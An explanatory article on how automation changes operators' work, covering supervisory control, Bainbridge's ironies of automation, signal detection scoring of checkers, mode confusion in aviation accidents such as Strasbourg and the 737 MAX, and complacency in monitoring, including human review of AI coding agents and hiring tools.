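# How automation affects the people who operate it: mental models, skills, motivation, health and blame

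## What is left for people to do when a job is automated

Automation is the use of machines to do all or part of a task that people used to do or could do. It rarely replaces everyone. A chemical plant with automatic controls still has control room staff, an airliner with an autopilot still has pilots, and a programmer whose software agent writes the code still has to decide what the code is for and whether it is good enough. A person who runs, supervises or checks an automated system as part of a job is its operator. Human factors, the study of how well people and equipment fit together, has covered operators since the Second World War. Research first dealt with the design of displays and controls, and later with how person and machine behave as one system. Computers that could run a process by themselves then changed the operator's job.

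Researchers call the new job supervisory control. The person sets goals, watches the machine and intervenes when needed. *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior* (Sheridan and Hennessy, 1984), a US National Research Council workshop report, traces the term to an analogy with managing staff. A manager gives general directions, and the staff turn them into detailed actions and report back a summary of the results. In the strict sense of the term, the computer also "closes the loop", meaning it repeatedly reads its sensors, compares the readings with a target and corrects the process without waiting for the person. The supervisor works in a cycle of planning, instructing the computer, monitoring it, intervening where automatic control falls short, and learning from the experience. Supervisors monitor and make small adjustments at short intervals, but apply what they have learned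 to their plans only at long intervals.

### An operator at a chemical plant

The Yokkaichi plant of ENEOS Materials, a Japanese maker of synthetic rubber, purifies the raw material butadiene in a distillation column. Conventional automatic control ran much of the process but could not manage two of the column's valves, so operators adjusted them by hand about every 15 minutes, according to Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant* (2026). They had to keep the column's liquid level steady while recovering as much waste heat as possible, and step in again whenever something disturbed the process.

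The automation company Yokogawa then trained a reinforcement-learning program, which improves by trial and error, on a simulator of the column. For six months the program recommended valve settings, and the operators reviewed them and typed in those they accepted. In January 2022 the program took direct control. It ran for 35 days without a manual takeover or a batch outside specification, and it has stayed in routine use for more than four years. The column uses about 40% less steam than it did under manual control. Yokogawa sponsored the coverage that reports these figures, but it is clear that the operators now watch the level instead of moving the valves. They can still stop the program and go back to conventional control.

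The operators took time to get used to this. In Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine*, a member of the plant's staff recalls several phone calls during the 35 days from operators asking whether they could stop the program, because it moved the valves in ways they had not thought of. The staff also remark that a person cannot work two valves at the same time. At a refinery in Kawasaki, an AI system tracks 24 operating factors and adjusts 13 valves at once, according to Indian Chemical News (2024). An operator can see whether such a system holds its targets, but following each of its moves is harder.

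### Four functions and degrees of automation

The word "automated" doesn't show which parts of a job a machine has taken over. During the six-month trial at Yokkaichi, the program worked out the valve settings and a person entered them by hand, so the machine had largely taken over choosing the action but not carrying it out. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) provides the standard scheme for separating the two. It divides a task into four functions: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying the action out. Each can be automated to any degree, from fully manual to fully automatic. The idea of degrees is older. The textbook *Engineering Psychology and Human Performance* (2015) credits it to Sheridan and Verplank, who proposed a ten-level scale in 1978.

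The table places four jobs on the scheme. The entries describe a typical arrangement, and each job has variants.

| Job | Gathering information | Analysing it | Choosing an action | Carrying it out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot with autopilot engaged | Mostly machine | Shared | Crew sets route and mode; computer picks the detailed moves | Machine |
| Endoscopist with a polyp detector | Clinician steers the camera | Shared | Clinician | Clinician |
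| Picker in a robotic warehouse | Machine | Machine | Machine | Robot brings the shelf; person takes the item |
| Programmer with an AI agent | Mostly machine | Mostly machine | Programmer sets the goal; agent picks the steps | Machine |

The endoscopist gives up the least of the job. GI Genius, a device used during colonoscopy, puts green squares on the video wherever its software detects a possible polyp. It does not diagnose or recommend treatment. According to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) in *Medical device aids clinicians in detecting potential irregularities during colon cancer screening*, the clinician decides whether the marked spot is a suspected lesion and what to do about it.

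In warehouse work, by contrast, automation can take over the decisions and leave people with the physical labour. Pickers at Amazon used to spend much of their time walking between shelves. *Algorithm for Robotic Picking in Amazon Fulfillment Centers* (Allgor and colleagues, 2023) describes how the company, after buying the robot maker Kiva Systems in 2012, redesigned its picking algorithm so that people and robots could work together at scale. Planning software now weighs shipment priority, staffing and the location of stock, according to the National Safety Council's *Effective Use of Custom Pick Planning Software*. In warehouses of this type, pickers supervise almost nothing and are left to reach for and grasp items, which *Human-Centric Order Picking*, a study of robotic warehouses made with a large e-commerce firm, describes as intense, stationary and repetitive work.

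An AI coding agent reads a codebase, plans a change, edits files and runs tests with little help, so the programmer's effort shifts to the beginning and end of the task. Developers in *The Work Behind Delegation* (2026) put much of their effort into plans and explicit constraints, because agents tended to drift from the product's purpose. In *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), 57% of the developers surveyed watched the agent's output and intervened when needed, and 65% wanted it to ask before changing critical, production or security-sensitive code. The autonomy they reported giving an agent varied far more between developers than between activities. Two people with the same job title and tool may therefore belong in different places in the table.

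Scales of automation are also applied to whole organisations. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) recommends that AI companies report how far AI has automated each kind of research task, on a scale from 0 to 5. It cites figures from the AI company Anthropic, whose model Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development and works fully autonomously on no measured part of it. Such scales describe how work is divided between people and machines, but it is more doubtful whether they predict how operators will behave. Jamieson and Skraaning, replying to the researcher Kaber, agree with him that models of this kind may not describe operators in complex real systems.

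### Bainbridge's argument

The work left to people can be hard even when a machine has taken over most of the job. Lisanne Bainbridge's classic paper *Ironies of Automation* (1983) explains why, drawing on process plants and some examples from the flight deck. Designers who regard operators as unreliable and inefficient try to remove them, but can automate only the tasks they know how to specify. The operator gets the remaining tasks, whether or not people do them well or the tasks belong together, and may get little support in doing them. The operator also has to cope with the designer's errors.

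The operator must monitor the automatic system and, when it fails, either take over or call someone more experienced. Taking over requires manual skill. An experienced operator moves a process to a new level with a few well-timed actions, while a novice overshoots and sets it swinging around the target. Bainbridge argues that this skill decays without use, so a veteran who has spent years monitoring may be a novice again. Such an operator also has trouble telling whether a strange reading comes from a fault in the plant or from their own clumsy correction a moment earlier.

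Knowledge fades in a similar way. People easily recall what they use often, and they come to understand a process by acting on it and seeing the effect, which they can't do in a classroom. Bainbridge suspected that the first automated plants relied on skills their operators had gained from manual control, and that later generations of operators would not have those skills.

Even a well-practised operator needs to know what the process is doing and where it is heading. Later researchers call this knowledge situation awareness. Bainbridge notes that manual operators might come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. An operator responding to an alarm about a sudden fault does not have that time. The process is also behaving abnormally and needs unusual handling, so the operator ought to be more skilled and less burdened than average.

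Monitoring is harder than it looks. People cannot keep up effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little happens. Alarms can alert the operator to problems, but then someone has to notice when the alarms fail. A developing fault may also go unnoticed because an automatic controller corrects for it until it no longer can. The company installed the computer because the computer decides faster than a person and takes more into account, so no person can check in real time that each decision is right. Bainbridge calls the monitor's job "an impossible task". The operator can only judge whether the decisions seem acceptable, and it is unclear on what basis they could do so if human judgement was not good enough to make the decisions in the first place.

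Her conclusion is that the most successful automated systems, which seldom need anyone to intervene, may need the greatest investment in training.

Experiments can measure how fast an unused skill declines, how well people stay attentive during an uneventful watch, how long they need to rebuild a mental picture of the process, and how much classroom knowledge they retain without practice. Bainbridge cites vigilance experiments for the half-hour limit on attention, but she treats the decay of manual skill as common knowledge and cites no source for it. Settling the claim that designers leave operators an arbitrary set of tasks would take a survey of engineering projects. Yokkaichi fits that claim only partly, because the engineers there looked for a task that kept operators busy and that conventional automation had failed to handle.

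The argument that monitoring is an impossible task has a gap, because checking a result can be much easier than producing it. An operator who could never have worked out the program's valve moves can still see that the column stays within 5% of its target level. The argument is strongest when results come late or when the harm is done before anyone can see it.

Bainbridge did not think that automation always leaves the operator worse off. She recommends automatic shutdown where shutting down is simple and cheap, and she accepts that staff at a plant with frequent alarms get plenty of practice. Relief from routine work can also free attention that an operator needs for other tasks. She reports simulator research by Ephrath and Young in which manual control gave better results on a single control loop, but the autopilot gave better results in a complex cockpit environment.

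The argument now appears in design rules. The human factors design standard of the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) requires that users have an active role at any level of automation, on the grounds that nobody can stay aware of a system's state passively. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) apply the argument to AI agents in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*. They maintain that long use of such agents wears down the abilities a person needs to oversee them. Their position paper rests on uneven evidence, some of it from people writing essays with chatbots and some from programmers' accounts of their own work. Bainbridge's operators had previously controlled the plant by hand, but Mitchell and colleagues also consider people who start using an agent while still learning the task and may never acquire the skill.

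### Hits, misses and false alarms

Researchers can use signal detection theory to score how well operators monitor. Each case either contains a fault or does not, and the operator either reports a fault or lets the case through, which gives four outcomes.

| | Checker reports a fault | Checker reports nothing |
|---|---|---|
| **Fault present** | Hit | Miss |
| **No fault** | False alarm | Correct pass |

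The theory assumes that every case makes an impression of some strength on the checker, that faults make a stronger impression on average, and that the two kinds of case overlap. The checker reports a fault whenever the impression exceeds a threshold. Sensitivity is how well the checker tells faults from normal cases, and the criterion is how readily the checker reports one. Let H be the share of faults that the checker reports and F the share of normal cases that the checker wrongly reports. In the simplest version, with normally distributed impressions of equal spread,

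sensitivity d′ = z(H) − z(F)

criterion c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

where z converts a proportion into standard deviations on the normal curve. A higher c means a more reluctant checker.

Suppose one inspector catches 84% of faults and raises false alarms on 16% of normal cases. His d′ is about 2 and his c is 0. A colleague catches 93% of faults but raises false alarms on 31% of normal cases. Her d′ is also about 2, and her c is about −0.5. She catches more faults because she reports them more readily, not because she is better at telling them from normal cases. If she had caught 93% with false alarms on only 7%, her d′ would be about 3, which would mean she was better at telling them apart.

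Checking is harder when faults are rare. If 10 cases in 10,000 are faulty, the first inspector will catch about eight of them and raise about 1,600 false alarms. An inspector with that record has reason to become more reluctant to flag cases, and will then miss more faults.

Real data seldom fill all four cells. In the trial that the FDA reviewed for GI Genius, the main analysis covered 263 patients. Clinicians found at least one laboratory-confirmed adenoma (a precancerous growth) or cancer in 55.1% of the patients they examined with the device and 42.0% of those they examined without it. With the device, they also took slightly more biopsies of lesions that were not adenomas. The percentages are shares of all patients, and nobody knows how many growths went unseen in either group, so they can't be used as hit rates. The extra finds matter to patients whatever the cause, but together with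 the extra biopsies they could mean that the device helped clinicians tell growths from normal tissue, made them more willing to take a sample, or both.

The same caution applies to approval rates, which don't show how well people check. Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, approve 97% of its permission requests, according to the company's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*. Anthropic suggests that review can become a habit, though it has an interest in saying so, because the mode it was introducing lets the agent run longer without interruption. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) also warns that people may keep approving an agent's actions while paying only superficial attention to the details. Both may well be right, but if 97% of the requests were harmless, a perfect checker would approve exactly that share. To judge people's checking, one would have to know how many of the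 harmful requests they approve.

### Four senses of responsibility

When a checker misses a fault, "who is responsible?" can have at least four meanings, which Douer and Meyer (2018) distinguish in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*. Role responsibility means the duties that a job assigns to a person, such as watching the column during a shift. Causal responsibility is how far the person's actions determined the outcome. Moral responsibility means that the person can fairly be praised or blamed, which philosophers usually take to require control and knowledge. Legal responsibility, or liability, is a legal duty to pay for harm or be punished for it.

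In manual work the four often fall on the same person. Douer and Meyer give several reasons why automation can separate them. An employer may assign a duty without the authority to carry it out, or the system may be too opaque for the operator to use the authority he or she has. Chance and the machine's behaviour may also determine the result almost regardless of what the operator does. For example, an operator may have the duty to stop a control program if it goes wrong, and a button for doing so. If the first visible sign of trouble is a spoiled product, pressing the button changes little about that batch, and the operator's causal share in the loss is small. The operator still had the duty, and may still bear the whole legal liability.

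## How operators come to understand a machine, and how they misunderstand it

To use a stop button well, an operator must know roughly what the machine will do if nobody presses it. A mental model is a person's beliefs about how a system works and what it will do next. A useful one covers the system's purpose, main parts, current mode, next behaviour and limits, but can leave out a great deal else. A driver can use cruise control without knowing how the car regulates its engine, but needs to know that braking switches cruise control off.

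Airline pilots need a larger mental model. An airliner's flight management system is a computer that can steer the aircraft along a planned route. Pilots can program a series of targets in advance, or set single ones, such as a heading or an altitude, on a separate panel. On the Boeing 737-300 they had at least five ways of changing altitude. The system also changes mode without a command. If a pilot sets too steep a climb, for example, it switches from the mode that holds the climb rate to one that protects the airspeed.

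Pilots build their model of this system from training, use and feedback. Sarter and Woods (1993), in *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application*, found that ground training and ordinary flying made pilots proficient at standard tasks but left gaps in their understanding of how the system was organised. They suggest that the gaps last because pilots can get by with a few well-practised methods and seldom meet situations that would expose a mistaken belief. When they do, poor feedback may keep them from noticing the mistake.

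### Two diagrams run side by side

Asaf Degani and Michael Heymann devised a formal way to find such mistakes. An analyst draws one state diagram of the machine and another of the machine as the user understands it. In both, each state is a mode and each arrow is an event that changes the mode. The analyst then runs the same events through both diagrams and looks for error states, where the machine is in one kind of mode and the user believes it is in another. The user's diagram can be simpler than the machine's, as long as it distinguishes the modes that matter for the task. A user in an error state is commonly said to have mode confusion.

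The 737-300's autothrottle, which sets engine thrust during takeoff, gives a small example. In simplified form it has three modes:

- PUSH: below 64 knots, the autothrottle drives the thrust levers forward to takeoff thrust. If the pilot pulls them back, it drives them forward again.
- HOLD: from 64 knots, takeoff thrust stays set, but the levers remain wherever the pilot moves them.
- IDLE: the levers are back and stay back.

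Suppose a pilot distinguishes only two modes, POWER ON (which covers PUSH and HOLD) and POWER OFF (which covers IDLE), and believes that pulling the levers back always switches from POWER ON to POWER OFF.

| Event | Machine | Pilot's model | Match? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takeoff run begins | PUSH | POWER ON | Yes |
| Aircraft passes 64 knots | HOLD | POWER ON | Yes |
| Pilot aborts at 80 knots by pulling the levers back | IDLE | POWER OFF | Yes |
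| Pilot aborts at 40 knots by pulling the levers back | PUSH | POWER OFF | No |

Three machine modes and two user modes make six possible pairs. An analyst who traces every event from the start finds that five can occur and that two of those are error states. One error state is the pair in the last row. The other occurs if the aircraft then accelerates past 64 knots, which puts the machine in HOLD while the pilot still believes the power is off.

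The pilot could avoid both by learning to tell PUSH from HOLD, or by disconnecting the autothrottle before pulling the levers back. That sequence leads to IDLE from either mode, so a pilot who always follows it is safe with only two modes in mind.

An analyst can use the method to show that a confusion is possible before anyone has flown the aircraft, but not to predict how often it will happen. The method also depends on the second diagram being right, which the analyst has to get from manuals, training courses or users.

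### Airline pilots in a simulator

Sarter and Woods tested 20 airline pilots on the aborted takeoff. Fourteen had flown the 737-300 in regular service and had an average of about 1,000 hours in "glass cockpits", which have computer screens in place of most dials. The other six were finishing their training on the 737-300. Each pilot flew an hour-long trip from Los Angeles to San Francisco in a simulator, with an instructor playing both co-pilot and air traffic controller. The researchers designed the flight to include situations likely to expose gaps in the pilots' knowledge, and they asked questions during its quiet phases.

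Fewer than six of the 20 pilots had trouble with routine tasks such as changing the route or setting up a holding pattern. But when asked how they would abort the takeoff at 40 knots, 16 did not mention disconnecting the autothrottle. Three of those 16 realised the omission when the researchers asked about it directly. Of the four who gave the right answer at once, one thought disconnecting the autothrottle was just standard procedure and did not know why it was done.

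Other situations gave similar results. Only one pilot could predict the full sequence of mode indications during the takeoff run. Three pilots could name all three ways to leave the automatic approach mode once the aircraft had locked on to the runway's guidance signals, and seven could name none. A controller might require a pilot to leave this mode to avoid a collision. When the researchers made the vertical guidance signal fail, some pilots took several minutes to notice, even though the symbols had disappeared from the display they were looking at.

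The pilots described how they would abort the takeoff but did not fly it. Two said they would hold the levers back by hand just in case, and others might have done the same if they had felt the levers move. Sarter and Woods doubt this, because a pilot who does not expect the levers to advance has little reason to guard against it. The sample was small and consisted of paid volunteers, so the percentages may not hold for pilots in general. Still, a few weak pilots are unlikely to account for so many wrong answers.

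Sarter and Woods found examples of such gaps in an earlier survey of 737-300 pilots at one airline. They sent a questionnaire to 887 pilots, and 135 replied. In one reported incident, air traffic control had told a crew to level off at 29,000 feet instead of the planned 31,000, and the crew had not entered the new cruising altitude in the computer. The aircraft flew past the point where it should have begun its descent, and its airspeed fell from 280 to 190 knots before the pilots worked out why. When they started the descent, the computer put the aircraft into a dive of 6,000 feet per minute to get back to the planned path.

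Another 28 reports concerned mode changes the pilots had not commanded. In the state diagram, these are arrows the machine follows by itself. An operator who doesn't know about such an arrow, or misses the small change on the display, ends up in an error state without doing anything.

### The Strasbourg crash

On 20 January 1992, an Airbus A320 of the French airline Air Inter hit a mountain while approaching Strasbourg at night, killing 87 of the 96 people on board. The pilots could set the autopilot's descent either as an angle in degrees or as a vertical speed in feet per minute. Both modes used the same knob and display window, and a push-button switched between them. In the window, "-3.3" meant a descent of 3.3 degrees and "-33" meant 3,300 feet per minute, according to the FAA's *Airbus A320-111*.

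The captain had briefed a descent angle of 3.3 degrees. The aircraft descended at about 3,300 feet per minute, roughly four times as fast as intended, and struck the ground about 45 seconds later. Investigators judged it quite probable that the crew had confused the modes or entered the wrong target value, and very improbable that the control panel had malfunctioned, but they could not establish either. If the crew confused the modes, they believed the machine was in angle mode when it was in vertical speed mode.

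Neither pilot noticed in time, which is harder to explain. According to the French Commission of Investigation's *Official Report into the accident on 20 January 1992 near Mont Sainte-Odile* (1993), the crew were concentrating on lining up with the runway and trusted the autopilot to control the vertical path safely. The guidance bars on the main display were centred, which pilots take to mean that all is well. But the bars compare the aircraft's path with the selected target, which the aircraft was following exactly. The commission adds that accident records show that in such situations a crew's mental image is extremely resistant to contrary evidence; people first find a reason why an odd reading is normal.

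Johnson and Pritchett (1995), in *Experimental Study of Vertical Flight Path Mode Awareness*, later recreated the suspected error for twelve airline pilots in a simulator at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. They told the pilots that the study was about landing in poor visibility. After three normal approaches, an experimenter acting as co-pilot secretly selected a descent of 3,200 feet per minute instead of 3.2 degrees. One pilot noticed immediately and asked for the right mode. Another took over by hand after losing about 1,500 feet. Six took over at about 500 feet above the ground, which would have been too late at Strasbourg, and four flew into the ground.

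All twelve were confused and worried by the steep descent, but only the first worked out its cause. Some asked for speed brakes or a slightly shallower angle, which made sense only if the aircraft was still in angle mode.

The experiment was harder than real flying in some ways. None of the pilots had flown an A320, the co-pilot had caused the error instead of catching it, and the simulator gave no ground-proximity warnings. The results therefore can't show how often crews would miss the error in service, but they do show that competent pilots can see that something is wrong, with the active mode displayed in front of them, and still not find the reason.

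The commission criticised the crew's cross-checking but also held that the design made such mix-ups more likely. In *Recommendations Relating to the Ergonomics of the Aircraft-Crew Interface* (1993), it asked for a display that left no doubt about the units. A vertical speed of 3,300 feet per minute now appears as "-3300". In terms of the two diagrams, the change leaves the machine's modes as they were and gives the pilot a better chance of noticing which one is active.

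### The 737 MAX

The Strasbourg crew had trained on their aircraft and could learn its two descent modes, but the flight crew manual for the Boeing 737 MAX did not mention the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). This software was meant to make the new aircraft feel the same to pilots as earlier 737s, and it could push the nose down without a command from them. In two crashes, a single failed sensor triggered MCAS, which pushed the nose down repeatedly, as Fortune (2020) reports. Lion Air flight 610 crashed in October 2018 and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 in March 2019, killing 346 people in total, according to JURIST's *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe* (2020).

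Boeing deliberately left MCAS out of the manual. AirInsight quotes the US House committee that investigated the aircraft as saying that Boeing asked the FAA to approve removing references to MCAS from the manual just hours after the FAA approved a redesign of the system, and that the FAA agreed. Boeing also rejected an MCAS indicator light, according to the House Transportation and Infrastructure Committee's *Final Committee Report*. The company had a commercial reason to play down differences from the older model, since it was trying to persuade regulators not to require expensive simulator training (Fox Business, *US House report blasts failures of Boeing, FAA in 737 MAX certification*).

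One argument for leaving such a function out of the manual is that pilots can recognise a fault's symptoms and apply a drill without knowing its cause, and a longer manual is harder to learn. Boeing assumed that pilots would respond within four seconds if the aircraft's tail surface moved without a command, whatever had moved it. But one of its test pilots had taken more than ten seconds in a simulator and considered the result catastrophic, according to Aviation Week's *Boeing Aware Of Pilot-Response Issues During MAX Certification, Report Finds*. One slow response does not establish how fast pilots react on average, but it does undermine a safety case that needed them to react in four seconds. Boeing did not tell the FAA about the test pilot's slow response.

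A description of MCAS in the manual would have given a crew a possible cause to consider when a faulty sensor led the system to keep pushing the nose down. Without that description, the pilot's mental model doesn't include what the machine is doing, and watching the instruments more closely does not add it.

### Systems without a list of modes

A manual can list an autopilot's modes, though the list may be incomplete, but nobody can write such a list for a system that has learned its behaviour from examples, such as a language model. Its developers know how they trained it and how it scored on tests, but they did not specify its response to each input. The operator's mental model is therefore largely a sense of where the system is reliable and where it makes mistakes.

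Before the current generation of AI agents, Gagan Bansal and colleagues studied how people learn where an AI errs and how updates can make that knowledge out of date. In an invented example, an AI reads 1,000 invoices and gets 100 wrong, all handwritten. A clerk who has learned this checks every handwritten invoice and catches all 100 errors. An update then cuts the errors to 50, but they now occur on printed invoices in foreign currencies. If the clerk keeps checking only the handwritten ones, all 50 errors get through, so the office has more uncaught errors than before even though the AI makes half as many.

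Telling the clerk what has changed would solve the problem here, because the errors fall into a recognisable group. It is much harder to build a mental model of errors scattered over cases with nothing obvious in common.

Operators can also be mistaken about which part of the work the AI does. For *Resume-ing Control*, Surati, Bellini and Black (2026) interviewed 22 US recruiters who used generative AI in hiring. Most felt that they alone made the decisions and that AI only helped with minor tasks. Yet they described using it to write job descriptions, interview questions and scoring guides, and to summarise what candidates had said. One recruiter said she could "almost blindly" forward the applicants her AI agent had approved, and still felt in control because she was responsible and had told the agent what to do.

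A recruitment director said his team had used an AI-written scoring guide that nobody had reviewed, and that it had led to inappropriate rankings. The seventh item did not belong in the guide, but the team noticed only when they were wondering whether they should have asked candidates about it. The recruiters' mental model of their tool lacked a basic fact, that it was helping to set the criteria by which they judged people.

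This is one manager's recollection, and the study did not compare AI-written guides with the recruiters' own or test whether using them changed who was hired. Recruiters who draft a guide with AI can still decide on the criteria by reading each item and deleting the bad ones. The interviews suggest that some recruiters skip this step because they regard the draft as clerical work.

Programmers who use AI agents are more likely to know that they have handed over a large part of the job, but they have difficulty keeping track of what the agent has done. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) cites interviews by Dhanorkar and colleagues in which developers described planning, monitoring and review as parts of overseeing an agent, and could find its code difficult to check. Unlike a pilot on final approach, a developer can usually stop the agent, read its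 changes and run tests before anyone uses them. Good checking can therefore make up for being unable to predict the agent well, as long as the developer understands the code well enough to spot errors.

### Prediction and confidence

Training, experience and explanations may make operators better at predicting what a system will do, or may only make them feel that they understand it. Researchers can test which has happened by asking operators what the system will do in new cases and how sure they are, then comparing their answers with what it does. If operators become more confident without predicting any better, the added confidence is harmful if it leads them to check the system less.

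Pilots with experience on the aircraft type did better in some parts of the Sarter and Woods simulator study. Nine of the 14 experienced pilots knew what the system would do if the pilot set an excessive climb rate, while none of the six still in training did. Experienced pilots were also much less likely to enter a new target and then forget to switch on the mode that would use it. But the two groups differed markedly on only three of the tasks in the flight. On the others, including the aborted takeoff, about 1,000 hours with the equipment had made no major difference, though the groups were too small to rule out a modest one.

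Confidence seems to grow more evenly. In the survey, 54% of pilots new to glass cockpits agreed that there were still features of the system they did not understand, compared with 11% of the 19 who had flown another glass-cockpit aircraft before. Some of that difference must reflect real knowledge. However, the pilots in the simulator had more trouble, and more serious trouble, than one would expect from the survey answers. One pilot said afterwards, "I never knew that I did not know this." Sarter and Woods take the mismatch as a sign that many were overconfident.

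The captain at Strasbourg had 8,806 flying hours but only 162 on the A320, and the commission thought that a crew more used to its instruments might have noticed the abnormal descent sooner. Johnson and Pritchett found no significant difference between pilots with many and few flying hours. But none of their pilots had flown the A320, so the result doesn't show whether practice on that aircraft would have helped.

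Pilots can also fail to apply what they learned in the classroom when they need it. Three of the 20 pilots in the simulator knew how the autothrottle changes mode during takeoff but did not use this knowledge when aborting the takeoff. Sarter and Woods call this inert knowledge. They recommend training pilots to move between modes in realistic situations, including rare ones, and continuing this training after they qualify. Their study gives good reasons for such training but did not test it.

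A mode label is about the simplest explanation of a machine's behaviour. In Johnson and Pritchett's simulator, the correct label was visible throughout and the experimenters had explained the modes beforehand, but only one pilot in twelve used it. The longer explanations that an AI system can attach to its output may work better, since they can give reasons, though readers can also find them convincing without getting better at predicting the next output. To test this, researchers could give one group of recruiters an AI tool's candidate scores and another group the same scores with explanations, then ask both groups to predict the tool's scores for new candidates. They could also add an irrelevant item to the scoring guide to see whether the explanations help recruiters notice it.

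## Watching a system that rarely fails, and taking over when it does

An operator can understand a machine well and still miss the moment when it goes wrong. Human factors researchers usually explain this as a series of steps. Faults are rare, so the operator pays less attention. The machine keeps working, so the operator comes to trust it and checks it less. The operator's picture of the process then goes out of date, which makes the takeover slow or mistaken. Experiments give some support to each step, but an operator who has paid attention throughout can also fail at the takeover.

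### Rare faults and falling attention

The half-hour limit on attention that Bainbridge cites comes from the psychologist Norman Mackworth. In his best-known test, people watched a pointer step round a blank clock face and reported the occasional double step. They missed more double steps as the session went on, and much of the increase came early. Researchers call this fall in detection the vigilance decrement, and have since found it in people who monitor computer networks for intrusions, run semi-automated trains or control industrial processes.

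Rare faults would cause trouble even for a checker who never got tired. Suppose an AI system produces 200 outputs an hour, or one every 18 seconds, and 1% of them are wrong. A checker catches 80% of the errors and wrongly stops 5% of the good outputs. The first row of the table shows an average hour.

| | Errors caught | Errors missed | False alarms | Share of stops that are justified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
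| Original checker, 1% of outputs wrong | 1.6 | 0.4 | 9.9 | 14% |
| More reluctant checker, 1% wrong | 1.1 | 0.9 | 2.0 | 36% |
| Original checker, 0.1% wrong | 0.16 | 0.04 | 10.0 | 1.6% |

About six of every seven stops are mistakes, and colleagues who have to deal with them will probably complain. In the second row, the checker has responded by stopping only 1% of good outputs. The checker's sensitivity is unchanged (a d′ of about 2.5), so the higher criterion cuts the share of errors caught to 56% and more than doubles the number missed. In the third row, the machine makes a tenth as many errors. Fewer errors get through, but nearly every stop is now a mistake.

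The same arithmetic applies to automated alarms in hospitals. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of how AI affects clinicians' diagnoses, describes a sepsis warning model that hundreds of US hospitals were using before anyone had evaluated it independently. When researchers tested it on 38,455 hospital stays, it missed two-thirds of sepsis cases, and only 12% of its alerts were correct. Clinicians had not recognised how poor it was because they saw its alerts one patient at a time.

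### Trust and reduced checking

Automation complacency means checking a system less than its failure rate and the stakes warrant. *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) provided the first experimental evidence of its effect on performance. Forty people flew four 30-minute sessions on a simple flight simulator. They steered and managed the fuel by hand while a program monitored the gauges and corrected malfunctions. The program missed some malfunctions, and the participants had to catch those themselves. Its reliability stayed constant for some participants and switched between low and high every ten minutes for others. After about 20 minutes, participants whose program had constant reliability were much worse than the others at noticing its failures.

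*Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992), an earlier report from the same research programme, gives more detail for 24 adults. Each ten-minute block contained 16 malfunctions, of which the program caught 14 at its high setting and 9 at its low one. After the fourth block, people with the variable program detected more than 80% of the malfunctions it missed, while detection in the constant group stayed low. The researchers switched the program off for the last 20 minutes. The constant group then improved but did not catch up with the variable group, although both groups had done equally well under manual control before the experiment began.

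The researchers think that when a machine always behaves the same way, people form a fixed opinion of it early on. That would explain why people whose program consistently missed 7 of every 16 malfunctions did no better than people whose program missed 2. If trust simply followed reliability, the people with the less reliable program should have watched more closely.

When watching the gauges was their only task, participants detected failures very efficiently, however reliable the program was. Mackworth's watchers missed signals even with nothing else to do, whereas the people in the simulator could watch well enough but gave their attention to the other tasks. The two lines of research therefore seem to concern different problems.

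It is also debatable whether the participants were complacent. The researchers had told them to concentrate on steering and fuel because the program would handle the gauges, though they remained responsible for anything it missed. Looking at the gauges less often was a reasonable response. The program also missed one malfunction in eight, which is too many to count as failing rarely. The researchers expected similar trouble with systems that are 99% reliable or better, but they did not test one.

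### A stale picture and a slow takeover

An operator who is out of the loop no longer follows the process closely enough to take over quickly and well. Endsley and Kiris studied this in 1995 using a navigation task with an expert system, a program that applies rules to recommend or make decisions. When the program failed, people with poorer situation awareness took longer to decide what to do. People who kept more control over the decisions lost less situation awareness.

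Endsley and Kiris think the most likely cause was a shift from active to passive processing. Someone choosing a route has to work out where things are and what will happen next, while someone given a route can read the same information without doing that work. If they are right, having operators watch the screen will not be enough to ensure they understand the situation.

The crash of Air France flight 447 is a well-known case of a failed takeover. In June 2009 the Airbus A330 was cruising at night from Rio de Janeiro to Paris when ice crystals blocked the tubes that measure its airspeed. The autopilot disconnected, and two co-pilots had to fly by hand while the captain was resting. The one at the controls pulled the nose up. The aircraft climbed, lost speed and stalled, meaning its wings no longer produced enough lift. The speed readings recovered and nothing else had broken, but within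 minutes the aircraft fell into the Atlantic, killing everyone on board.

An alarm announced that the autopilot had disconnected, and the co-pilots responded at once, but they did not understand the aircraft's state. According to the French investigators, the crew never identified the stall. The instruments made it harder to recognize because the software rejected its own readings at very low speeds. The stall warning therefore stopped while the aircraft was still stalled, and could start again when the pilot correctly lowered the nose. The co-pilots had also not trained for manual flight at high altitude with unreliable airspeed. The accident shows that a quick reaction can be wrong if the operator has had no time to work out what is happening, and that a machine may hand over control just when the information is at its worst, though one accident cannot show how much each of these factors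 mattered.

### Whether more automation makes failures worse

If passive operators lose track of the process, then more automation should improve results when the machine works and worsen them when it fails. Onnasch and colleagues (2014) tested this in a meta-analysis of 18 experiments that compared at least two degrees of automation. They used rank correlations, which run from −1 (the outcome always falls as automation increases) to +1 (it always rises). The average was 0.51 for routine performance, −0.34 for performance after people had to return to manual work, and −0.29 for situation awareness. The harm was most likely when automation went from helping people analyse information to helping them choose an action.

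Results from individual experiments varied widely around these averages. Endsley and Kiris's study scored −0.84 for both situation awareness and performance after a failure. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999), which tested intermediate levels of automation as a way to keep operators involved, scored 0.60 for situation awareness and almost zero for performance after a failure.

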